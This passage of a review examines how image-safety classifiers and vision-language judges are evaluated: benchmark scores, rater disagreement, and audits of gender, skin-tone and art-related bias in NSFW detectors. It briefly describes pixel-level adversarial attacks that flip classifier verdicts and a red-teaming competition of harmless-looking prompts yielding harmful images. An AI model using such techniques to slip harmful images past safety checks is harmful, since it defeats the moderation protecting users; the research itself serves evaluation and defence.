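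This is better evidence about style than the comparison between LAION-5B and Lexica, because the content stayed the same. However, there were only seventeen originals, and the classifiers had judged all of them correctly, so any change could only lower the score. Still, selection alone does not easily explain an effect that grows with the strength of the style. The earlier hypothetical case of a safety method that only makes pictures more painterly is therefore realistic.

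### Wording and tiny changes

A VLM's classifications depend on the prompt as well as the image. Using the three prompts described earlier on the same images, GPT-4V had an overall F1 of 0.61 with the bare request, 0.68 with the prompt that included definitions, and 0.71 with the one that also told it to forget its own definition. Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over the three answers and counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

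The definitions in the prompt gave GPT-4V some help that it would not have in a live service. For an image from the hate searches, the prompt defined only hateful content. A developer screening new pictures would not know which category to define and would have to list them all, which might produce more false flags or more misses.

The researchers also altered images that each classifier had classified correctly, by amounts too small to notice. After random changes, every classifier they tested still classified at least 94% of these images correctly. They then used each classifier's internal calculations to find changes of the same size that would push it towards the wrong answer. Under the strongest version of this attack, the five conventional classifiers still classified less than 1% of the images correctly, while LLaVA did so for 71% of web images and 59% of generated ones.

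An ordinary accuracy test resembles the random changes, because nobody has picked the images for their effect on the score. Reward training does search for images with better scores, but it doesn't adjust pixels one by one as this attack does, so the attack can't be used to predict how far training would go wrong. The attack does show that a classifier can be right about an image and wrong about a nearly identical one.

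### A check on newer generators

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers before choosing one to assess images from seven newer generators. Two people labelled 400 randomly chosen generated images as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. The sampling error on the last figure is about three percentage points either way.

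The checker did poorly partly because it looks only for sex and nudity, while Leng and colleagues also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe. Its 59.0% would therefore be a bad estimate of how well it detects nudity.

The 89.2% figure means that the service disagreed with the human labels on about 43 images, but it does not separate misses from false flags. The measured unsafe rate for the sample could be anywhere from about 11 points too low, if all 43 were misses, to 11 points too high, if all were false flags. If there were some of each, the errors could cancel out.

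Some of the differences between generators that Leng and colleagues later measured are too large to come from errors of this size alone. On one set of long, detailed prompts, the service flagged an average of 61.3% of images from Janus Pro and 28.0% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. TokenFlow's 30.0% is too close to Stable Diffusion's figure to tell which of those two is safer.

### Classifiers on other people's images

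Developers usually test a classifier on images they collected and labelled in the same way as its training data. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can inflate the classifier's scores. It compares eleven evaluators, some on their developers' own images and some on sets from elsewhere. The table gives F1 for seven of them on three sets: UnsafeDiff, the generated images that came with MultiHeaded; SMID, the photographs that Q16's developers used for training; and the roughly 2,000 test images of UnsafeBench. PerspectiveVision is a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained on the rest of UnsafeBench.

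| Evaluator | UnsafeDiff | SMID | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.358 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.942 (own set) | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 (own set) |
| LlavaGuard | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.489 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| ImageGuard | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |

MultiHeaded's score fell from nearly perfect on its own dataset to 0.175 on SMID. PerspectiveVision's fell by about 0.2 on one outside dataset and 0.3 on the other. Some of this comes from different definitions, because SMID counts an image as unsafe if people rate it as immoral, which is much broader than MultiHeaded's five categories. Whatever the reason, a published score may not hold for someone who reuses it on a different dataset.

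Li and colleagues built their own classifier, ImageGuard, by training a VLM on about 68,000 images labelled by ten annotators. Two annotators labelled each image, and a third did so if they disagreed. Training on this data raised the model's F1 on the team's own test images from 0.551 to 0.840, while changes to the model's design and training added only another 0.02. On the three outside sets, ImageGuard scored between 0.683 and 0.704, well below its score on the team's own images, but its scores varied less across those sets than any other evaluator's in the table.

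The scores above are F1 for the "unsafe" class. Li and colleagues also average ImageGuard's F1 for unsafe images with its F1 for safe images. On UnsafeDiff, the unsafe-class score is 0.689 and the average is 0.808. Two papers could therefore report numbers that far apart for the same classifier on the same images, depending on which definition of F1 they use.

GPT-4o scored 0.555 on UnsafeBench, surprisingly lower than the 0.717 that Qu and colleagues report for the older GPT-4V on their test images. The gap is weak evidence that the newer model was worse, because the two teams gave the models different instructions. GPT-4V's score varied enough with the wording of its instructions that this difference could explain much of the gap.

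Outside images can also make an easy test. Qu and colleagues report that PerspectiveVision reached an average F1 of 0.836 on five outside sets, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.830. They describe three of the five as containing only unsafe images: 1,800 pornographic pictures, 594 of self-harm and 132 of violent behaviour. A program that flagged everything would score a perfect 1 on those three. PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and 0.675 on the other two.

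### Telling a judge what to look for

The range of risky images a classifier covers can matter more than its accuracy within that range. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote and collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including pornography, weapons, company logos and political figures. They tested different filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by generating two images for each prompt and counting the prompts that still produced at least one risky image.

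With no filter, 97.6% of the explicit pornography prompts produced a risky image. The LAION detector cut this to 17.2%, while Q16 cut it only to 83.4%. For bloody content, Q16 cut the rate from 67.6% to 18.0%, while the LAION detector cut it only to 67.0%. Neither tool reduced the rate for logos much. The average rate across all 14 categories fell from 79.0% to 66.2% with the LAION detector and to 51.0% with Q16.

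These numbers measure only how often the filters miss risky pictures. Every prompt in the test was meant to produce something risky, so a filter that blocked every picture would get a perfect result. Combining the two image filters with two filters that read the prompt lowered the average to 8.9%, but the test doesn't measure how many harmless pictures the combination would block.

Zhang and colleagues needed a classifier that covered all 14 categories, so they used a small vision-language model (VLM) with 3 billion parameters. For each prompt, they gave the VLM a description of what to look for in the image, based on people's notes about that prompt. The notes for a prompt about a samurai beheading an enemy, for example, mention a visible sword and explicit combat. The VLM then answered yes or no to whether the image was risky. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, far higher than that of existing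 detectors.

This question is much easier than "Is this image unsafe?", which explains how such a small model could do so well. The method suits a fixed set of prompts with notes for each one. It is of little use to a service whose users write their own prompts, and it would label as safe any image whose harm was not in the notes.

### Harm that is not visually obvious

The tests so far mostly concern pictures that look harmful. Newer generators can also render readable text and tidy layouts, which lets them make forged certificates, fake payment screens and clear diagrams of dangerous procedures. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this "functional visual harm", because the danger lies in how someone can use the picture. One of their examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication. They sent 669 requests of this kind to 11 current generators,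 which refused 2.45% of them on average.

The test of safety classifiers used 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types, such as guides, notices and app screens. The first six rows below show dedicated safety models. The rest show general vision-language models with two different sets of instructions.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
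|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, step-by-step conditions | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

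If a generator produced only images like these 500, its unsafe rate as measured by LlavaGuard would be 1.6%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images about equally often, so its flags gave almost no information about harm in this test, and Rogan and Gladen's correction would be useless.

This test includes little nudity or gore, so it doesn't show that these models are bad at finding either. Most of them were trained to detect harm that is visible in the picture. That narrower scope doesn't fully explain the results, because Zhu and colleagues gave ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral a written policy that covered fraud, forgery and dangerous medical advice, and both still missed more than half of the harmful images. ImageGuard's result is also less certain, because the researchers had to repair its published configuration to make it run as they believed its developers intended.

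Llama Guard 4 found nearly three times as many harmful images when it received the prompt along with the image. This is useful for blocking requests but risky for grading a generator, because the classifier may flag a harmless image if its prompt was harmful. The 0% false positive rate in this test does not rule this out, because the harmless images came from harmless requests.

Zhu and colleagues designed the method that gave the best results. For each of five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority, a VLM checks three conditions separately and then looks for context that would make the picture harmless. With GPT-5.4, the method raised recall from 62.6% to 90.8%. However, the researchers used the same five functions to write the prompts for the harmful images, which gave the method an advantage it would not have on other kinds of harm.

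The row of zeros may also understate how often the classifiers flag harmless images. A classifier that flags none of 200 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The harmless images were ordinary ones from a single generator, GPT Image 2, and the researchers excluded anything with deceptive or dangerous content. An image of a sample phishing message for a staff training course would be a harder test, and many false flags in real use may come from such images.

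Current VLMs agreed closely with human raters when Zhu and colleagues gave them more information: the prompt, a scoring guide and a label for the intended harm. Three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored generated images from 1 to 5 on how fully each image carried out the harmful request and how usable it would be for that purpose. On 300 images, the models' average scores differed from those of human raters by 0.20 to 0.35 points, and the rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94. These figures also cover a third score, for how well the image matched its prompt. As with Zhang and colleagues' small VLM, the harm to look for was specified in advance.

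### Moving to another generator

Error rates from these tests may not apply to a new generator. The generated images in UnsafeBench came mostly from early Stable Diffusion models, using prompts that people chose to share. UnsafeBench also excluded 29% of the Lexica images as impossible to label, but a classifier in real use has to score such images too.

Damaged images can distort a comparison even when the classifier judges them correctly. Leng and colleagues found that some generators produced garbled shapes or stray text when given complicated prompts. They made ten images with each generator for each of 50 prompts from the message board 4chan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80.0% of the time, while none of the five newer-style generators built on language models exceeded 4.5%. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones hardly changed the damage rates, so the unsafe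 words were not the main cause.

OpenAI's moderation service classified 99.4% of the damaged images from the unsafe prompts as safe. That is presumably right, since a garbled picture shows nothing harmful. If so, the lower unsafe rate is real for those prompts, but it comes from the generator's failure to follow them and could disappear in a more capable version. When Leng and colleagues translated their long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because they produced only damaged or unrelated images.

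Damaged images may also have made the service look more accurate than it is. They are easy to classify as safe, and the random sample of 400 images from all seven generators probably included many of them. If so, the 89.2% agreement overstates how well the service would do on images from a generator such as Janus Pro, which produced no damaged images in the 4chan test.

The choice of prompts can change which of two generators has more of its images flagged. In its supplement, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests the same generators on several sets of prompts, using the LAION detector for pornography and Q16 for other content. On I2P, the classifiers flagged 33.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23.1% of those from FLUX, a newer generator. On the paper's own prompts, they flagged 69.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75.8% for FLUX.

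FLUX looks safer on the first set and less safe on the second. For the second set, the researchers kept only prompts that had produced risky images on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which would raise FLUX's rate. FLUX may also follow these prompts' clearer wording better than the older model does. The two classifiers may also make different errors on FLUX's pictures than on Stable Diffusion's.

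## How far people agree on what is unsafe

Q16's 96% accuracy means that it agreed with a particular group of people about 96% of the time. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, had asked these people to rate photographs for use in psychology experiments on moral judgment, not to judge whether the pictures were safe. The raters were 1,812 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and 904 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne.

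Raters completed the sentence "This image portrays something…" on a scale from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). About 35 people rated each photograph, including at least five liberals, five conservatives and five people with other views.

Whether a picture portrays something blameworthy is a different question from whether the picture is offensive or threatening. A news photograph of soldiers abusing a prisoner portrays something blameworthy, though a newspaper may be right to print it, and an explicit photograph of a happy couple may portray nothing blameworthy. The same raters also scored each image from unpleasant to pleasant. Those scores are arguably closer to what Q16 is supposed to detect, but Schramowski and colleagues used the moral ratings.

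### What an average leaves out

Suppose 30 people rate two photographs. All 30 give the first a 2. For the second, 20 people give a 1 and 10 give a 4. Both photographs average 2.0, below the cut-off of 2.5, so both become "inappropriate" examples for Q16, even though a third of the raters found the second mildly praiseworthy.

The standard deviation of the moral ratings for the real photographs ranged from about 0, where nearly everyone agreed, to about 1.5, slightly more than in the invented split (1.4). Q16's developers dropped images with middling average ratings, which removes many divisive images but not those where clearly more people took one side than the other.

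The cut-off also makes some labels depend on who happened to rate the image. For most images, the average rating is accurate to within about half a point. A photograph that averaged 2.4 could easily have averaged 2.7 with different raters, and Q16's developers would then have left it out.

Crone and colleagues found only "fair" agreement between individual raters on morality but "excellent" reliability for the average ratings, so another group of similar people would probably produce nearly the same averages. Q16 therefore learned a real pattern, but it is the average moral view of American online workers and Melbourne students. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that people from other cultures might judge differently. They suggested a model that learns each annotator's view separately and uses disagreement to decide which images a person should check.

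### Images that people flag and machines pass

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts, such as a request for a sleeping horse in ketchup, that produce harmful images. Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. Five professional safety raters judged each pair, and an image counted as unsafe unless at least three of them called it safe. The researchers also ran seven proprietary image classifiers and gave an image a machine label of unsafe if any of them put the probability of harm above 50%.

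The raters found 70.5% of the images unsafe. The classifiers missed about 14% of the unsafe images (9.9% of all the images) and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Stable Diffusion's own checker, which covers only sex and nudity, missed 60% of the unsafe images.

The 14% would be much higher if the submitters' judgments were used as the labels, because every image in the set had a submitter who considered it harmful, and the classifiers passed 35.6% of the images. The submitters were competing for points, so they may have been too quick to see harm, although they earned points only when the raters agreed with them.

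The table shows how many images submitters and raters assigned to each type of harm. The last column gives the classifiers' recall on unsafe images that at least two raters assigned to that type.

| Type of harm | Submitters | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters | Classifiers' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 | 99.5% |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 | 58.8% |
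| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 | 23.5% |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 | 30.0% |

Submitters, raters and classifiers nearly agree on which images are sexual. For stereotypes, the number of images falls from 407 to 3 when a majority of raters has to confirm the label. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. The counts don't show whether the submitters or the raters were right, but a classifier trained on the majority labels would have almost no examples of stereotypes to learn from. The recall figures for stereotypes and hate are rough because they come from only about 17 and 10 images, respectively.

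### The same images, judged by 637 people

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 of the competition's pairs to a more varied group of people and published the ratings as a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, and had 637 left after removing careless raters. Each person rated about 50 pairs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful the image was to them and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Each pair received about 32 responses.

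Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale that works like kappa. The researchers had deliberately favoured pairs on which the earlier raters disagreed, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images. Leng and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.786 on 400 randomly chosen images, and UnsafeBench's three reached 0.47, but these studies used different images and a simpler choice of labels.

Women tended to give higher harm scores than men, and Black raters higher than White raters. A random woman's score was higher than a random man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. When people judged how others would react, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

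Even modest differences between groups of raters can change a label. In simulations, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed.

However, people in the same group agreed with each other barely more than they did with outsiders. Agreement within a single gender, age band or ethnic group was between 0.23 and 0.27, while agreement between a group and everyone else was between 0.23 and 0.25. Young Black raters, the most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity, reached 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for people's viewpoints, which seems too strong, because someone's group helps predict the average score but is of little use in predicting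 that person's verdict on a particular picture.

Part of the difference between groups may also come from how people use the scale, since one person's 2 may be another's 3. A group can give high scores throughout without being any better at telling severe harm from mild harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures to separate how raters use the scale from how well they respond to severity. The first measures whether a reference group is more likely to call an item unsafe when a rater scores it higher, and the second measures how well the rater's scores separate unsafe items from safe ones.

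All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or Britain, so the differences between its ethnic groups are weak evidence of how countries differ. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 26,000 examples of harmful or faulty images from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft, a problem that adding more British raters would probably not have revealed.

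### Careless raters, vague rules and different values

Some disagreement comes from careless rating. To catch it, DIVE included five harmless pairs, such as a photo of an Irish dog, and looked for suspicious habits such as finishing very quickly. It then reviewed the flagged raters by hand, because there may be a good reason for an unusual answer. In Adversarial Nibbler, a tenth of the items had known answers, and raters got 92% of those right on average. Plenty of disagreement remained after these checks, so carelessness can't be the main explanation.

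Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes because the mistakes partly cancel out. It doesn't correct a bad habit that many raters share, such as clicking "not harmful" to finish sooner, and clearer rules don't help raters who don't read them.

Vague definitions cause a different problem, because even attentive people may interpret the question differently. In DIVE, White raters gave the same images an average score of 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.15 for harm to others. A form that asked only "Is this harmful?" would mix these two judgments. *Just a strange pic*, a 2025 analysis of annotators' comments, describes reactions that the safety categories did not cover. Annotators called distorted faces "scary", found some pictures "weird", and worried that other pictures could revive someone's trauma. Two people who found such a picture equally unpleasant might still disagree about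 whether to mark it unsafe.

Clearer rules can resolve this kind of disagreement by stating whose harm counts and whether a disturbing but non-violent picture is unsafe. Adding raters without clarifying the rule only gives a more precise estimate of how people interpret it. Some pictures are also ambiguous, such as Crone and colleagues' example of a scene that could show either play-fighting or assault. An "unsure" option at least lets raters record the ambiguity.

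People can also disagree when they understand both the picture and the rule. Given an image from the DIVE prompt "muslim drinking", one rater may see an insult to a religion, while another sees a man with a glass. A detailed rule can get both to give the same label, but one of them then has to set aside their own view. Mishra and colleagues distinguish crowd raters, who report what they think, from trained raters, who apply prescribed guidelines. High agreement among trained raters is good evidence that the guidelines are clear, but not that the public accepts them.

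Adding raters can help measure a conflict of values, but it can't settle one. Suppose 60% of people would call a picture unsafe. The majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe only 68% of the time, compared with about 85% for a panel of 25. If researchers use panels of five, a classifier that always matches the public's majority view will seem to be wrong on nearly a third of such pictures. Larger panels would make this error less common, but 40% of people would still disagree with the majority label.

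### Keeping the split instead of the majority

Majority labels can also hide a difference between generators. Suppose two generators each make 100 pictures, and a majority of people object to 10 from each. If 95% of people object to each of the first generator's 10 pictures and 55% object to each of the second's, both generators have an unsafe rate of 10%, although most people would consider the first one's failures much clearer. Publishing the share of people who object to each picture would show the difference.

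DIVE keeps every rating, so other researchers can calculate these shares. But when the team compared the ratings with classifiers, it reduced each pair to its most common score, which only about half of the raters had given.

Two projects from 2026 keep some of the disagreement, but the votes come from AI models, not people. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sorts users' requests and models' responses into five levels. The "safe" and "unsafe" levels require a unanimous vote of three models, and the three levels between them record disagreement. For images on their own, it keeps only those on which two OpenAI models agreed, which removes the contested ones. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) keeps split votes on images. If three models continue to disagree, three stronger ones vote, and a 2–1 result marks the label as uncertain.

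This is an easy way to find difficult images, but it doesn't measure how much people disagree, because the models may all miss the same problems. In DIVE, two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, and the majority of the competition's professional raters all called 307 of the 450 bias pairs safe. Compared with DIVE's raters, all three had high false negative rates on bias. Looking only for disagreement between models would have missed the dispute among people in many of these cases.

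### One policy or several

With a single written policy, users can find out what is allowed, and researchers can grade two generators by the same standard. Some content, such as sexual images of children, should not depend on anyone's settings. But whoever writes the policy may overlook harms that others notice. DIVE's results on bias suggest that this happens, although the researchers did not know the professional raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the guidelines or the raters' own experience caused the misses.

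The case for several policies is strongest when people want different things from a generator. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different needs, and they let people choose openly among four settings for their safety method. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a classifier that follows a policy written by the user, without retraining.

Using a model to predict a group's views is much harder to defend. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate images from the perspective of each of their 30 groups. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with the groups' actual ratings, compared with 0.02 when the prompt did not mention a group. But only the prompts that named a group included an explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so some or all of the improvement could come from it. In any case, 0.23 is too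 weak for the model to replace human raters. People in the same group also disagree so much that even a perfect model of a group's average would often be wrong about its members.

It is better to compare generators under one fixed policy and to publish, for each picture in a sample, the share of people in a varied group who object to it. A service can still offer stricter or looser settings, as long as users choose them rather than the service guessing from their age or ethnicity. Publishing these shares would change little for explicit sexual images, on which people and classifiers already mostly agree. It matters far more for stereotypes, where a low unsafe rate may only mean that the raters or classifiers did not recognise what other people object to.

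## Audits of who and what gets flagged

Many photographs that show skin are harmless, such as those of swimmers, patients or dancers. A classifier could make far more mistakes on such pictures of women than of men, and its overall error rate would not show the difference. Several audits have therefore compared groups of people directly.

### Commercial "raciness" scores

The best-known audit is The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs through image moderation services that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The photographs showed men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involve partial nudity. Some of these services also score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is.

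The classifiers made obvious errors on medical pictures. Google's service gave its highest raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination, and Amazon's labeled the same photograph "explicit nudity". Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and classified a photograph of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

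The journalists also compared similar pictures of women and men. Microsoft's service gave a raciness score of 96% to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14% to one of two men in underwear. Mauro then photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers, and the picture scored below 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of his chest, the score rose to 97%, and with the bra held next to him it was 99%. This test is the most informative part of the investigation because only the bra changed. The service had evidently learned to associate bras with sexual content, like the hypothetical classifier that associated beds with pornography.

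The Guardian published scores for selected examples, not error rates for all the women and men in its set, so the size of the gender gap is unknown. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's initial results did not suggest that false positives disproportionately affected women, but the article gives no figures for this. Google said it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate, but that review does not happen if a customer acts on the labels automatically.

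The journalists suspected that such scores also affect how many people see a post. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the photograph of the women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the one of the men got 655. LinkedIn mentioned automated techniques, human reviews and reports from members in its statement, but did not say whether it used this service. A single pair of posts can't show that a raciness score caused the difference in views.

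Microsoft also made the test harder to repeat. In June 2021, anyone could test a picture on its demonstration page, but by July the journalists needed an account and had to write code.

### Error rates by gender, skin tone and age

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) provide the missing error rates in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, but for open classifiers, so their results can't show whether the commercial services have changed. They tested the LAION detector, the Stable Diffusion checker and NSFW-CNN, a neural network that sorts images into five classes, including "porn" and "sexy". The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which was gathered from the web, and MSCOCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. Other researchers had already labelled the people in them by perceived gender and skin tone, and those in GCC also by age.

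Leu and colleagues treated every photograph as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

| Photographs | LAION detector | Stable Diffusion checker | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, women | 18.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| GCC, men | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| MSCOCO, women | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| MSCOCO, men | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| GCC, lighter skin | 8.4% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| GCC, darker skin | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
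| GCC, ages 0–14 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| GCC, ages 15–29 | 12.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| GCC, ages 30–64 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| GCC, ages 65 and over | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |

On GCC, the LAION detector flagged photographs of women 28 times as often as photographs of men. It flagged only one of 11,685 photographs without people. The Stable Diffusion checker had a much smaller gender gap on GCC and almost none on MSCOCO.

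Some of the LAION detector's gap may come from the photographs, because GCC's collection rules were fairly loose and it could contain more suggestive pictures of women than of men. The gap was 17.9 percentage points on GCC and 4.3 on MSCOCO. However, most of the flagged pictures of women that Leu and colleagues looked at showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera.

To find out which parts of a picture most affected the LAION detector's score, researchers hid random parts of each flagged picture and recorded how the score changed. Faces had the most influence in almost every case. In one picture, a woman's face mattered most even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. This suggests that the detector associates women's faces themselves with pornography.

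Such a bias can make a generator look safer when it only produces fewer pictures of women. Suppose a generator makes only safe pictures of people, half of them of women, and the LAION detector flags them at its GCC rates. The measured unsafe rate is 9.6%. If an update reduces the share of women to a quarter, the measured rate falls to 5.1%, although all the pictures were already safe. A reward based on the same scores would encourage that change, and a training-data filter based on them would remove more pictures of women than of men.

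All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, on both MSCOCO and GCC. That doesn't mean they work better for people with darker skin, since Leu and colleagues did not measure false negatives, partly because of ethical concerns about downloading and keeping NSFW images. A classifier that responds weakly to nudity on darker skin would produce fewer false flags but also miss more pornography. In a test of a generator, that error would make sexual pictures of darker-skinned people look safe.

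The skin-tone results are also less certain than the gender results. GCC had only 1,048 usable photographs of people with darker skin, compared with 8,607 of people with lighter skin. NSFW-CNN's 0.1% represents one photograph. The figures combine women and men, so a different gender mix in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

Of the classifiers, the Stable Diffusion checker had the highest false positive rate for children, at 9.1%. Many of the pictures of children that the classifiers flagged showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues could not explain the higher rates for children, but a likely reason is that the checker lowers its thresholds for images that resemble depictions of children. This precaution produces more false flags, which a developer may reasonably accept to avoid missing sexual images of children.

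The checker also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, probably because they look similar to some of its sexual concepts. Neither of the other classifiers flagged these foods.

### Nudity in art

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three other classifiers: NudeNet's older whole-image classifier; OpenNSFW2, based on a model from Yahoo; and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They ran them on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed or restricted, supplied by Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online censorship of art. They also used 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

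The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| All WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| WikiArt, female nudes | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt, male nudes | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, by about three percentage points. OpenNSFW2 showed no such gap overall. Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was more lenient in general and no better at recognising art.

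The kind of artwork affected flagging more than gender did. All three classifiers flagged the censored works much more often than the WikiArt nudes. Two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which probably resemble pornographic photographs more than most WikiArt paintings do.

Flagging rates also varied by painter. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by Zinaida Serebriakova but 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Serebriakova painted fairly realistic bodies, while Modigliani's are elongated and simplified, so realism may explain this difference too. Pose and setting may also contribute, since the censored works that all three classifiers flagged tended to place the body near the centre with little around it.

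Riccio and colleagues count all of this art as safe, so they treat every flag as an error. A service that bans all nudity would consider it correct to flag the nudes and an error to pass them. Every WikiArt picture in the set is a nude, and NudeNet passed 92% of them. Researchers who used NudeNet to count nudity in a generator's output would miss most nudes of this kind. The result agrees with Qu and colleagues' experiment, in which classifiers became less accurate as an oil-painting style grew stronger.

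Further training on art helped the classifiers with some art but not all. Riccio and colleagues trained each of the three on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three then correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources, but they still flagged around 40% of the censored works, and Private Detector flagged about twice as many of these as before. Training on older paintings evidently did little to help the classifiers recognise contemporary art.

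The researchers had more success comparing CLIP embeddings of the images with those of ten phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. But it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, while NudeNet caught 95.8%, so the improvement on art came partly from flagging fewer images of both kinds.

Neither audit recorded body size or disability, and both divided people into female and male. The classifiers flagged few men, and Leu and colleagues noticed that many of these men had feminine or gender-nonconforming features, but did not count how many. Riccio and colleagues write that older programs that measured how much of an image was skin could wrongly flag people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. Most current classifiers use neural networks instead, so that finding does not show how they treat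 larger people.

### Sexualised pictures or a biased detector

Researchers also use NSFW detectors to study whether generators and search engines sexualise women. A higher flag rate for women could mean that the pictures of women are more sexual, that the detector flags pictures of women more readily, or both. The earlier formula for the measured unsafe rate applies to each group separately, and the detector's recall and false positive rate can differ between groups.

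DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) used Google's moderation service to score Google's image search results. The service marked over 40% of the results for Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 4% for American women and 5% for German women. Journalists then looked through all the flagged pictures, which could reveal false flags but not racy pictures of American or German women that the service had missed.

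Other parts of DW's investigation are harder to attribute to the detector. Searching for "Brazilian women" in English produced 41 flagged pictures out of 100, while the same phrase in Portuguese produced 9. If the detector were biased against Brazilian women in general, that would affect both searches. DW also examined the websites behind the pictures, using keywords and manual review instead of the image detector. It found that 61 of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women" led to sites that objectified women, compared with 16 for "German women".

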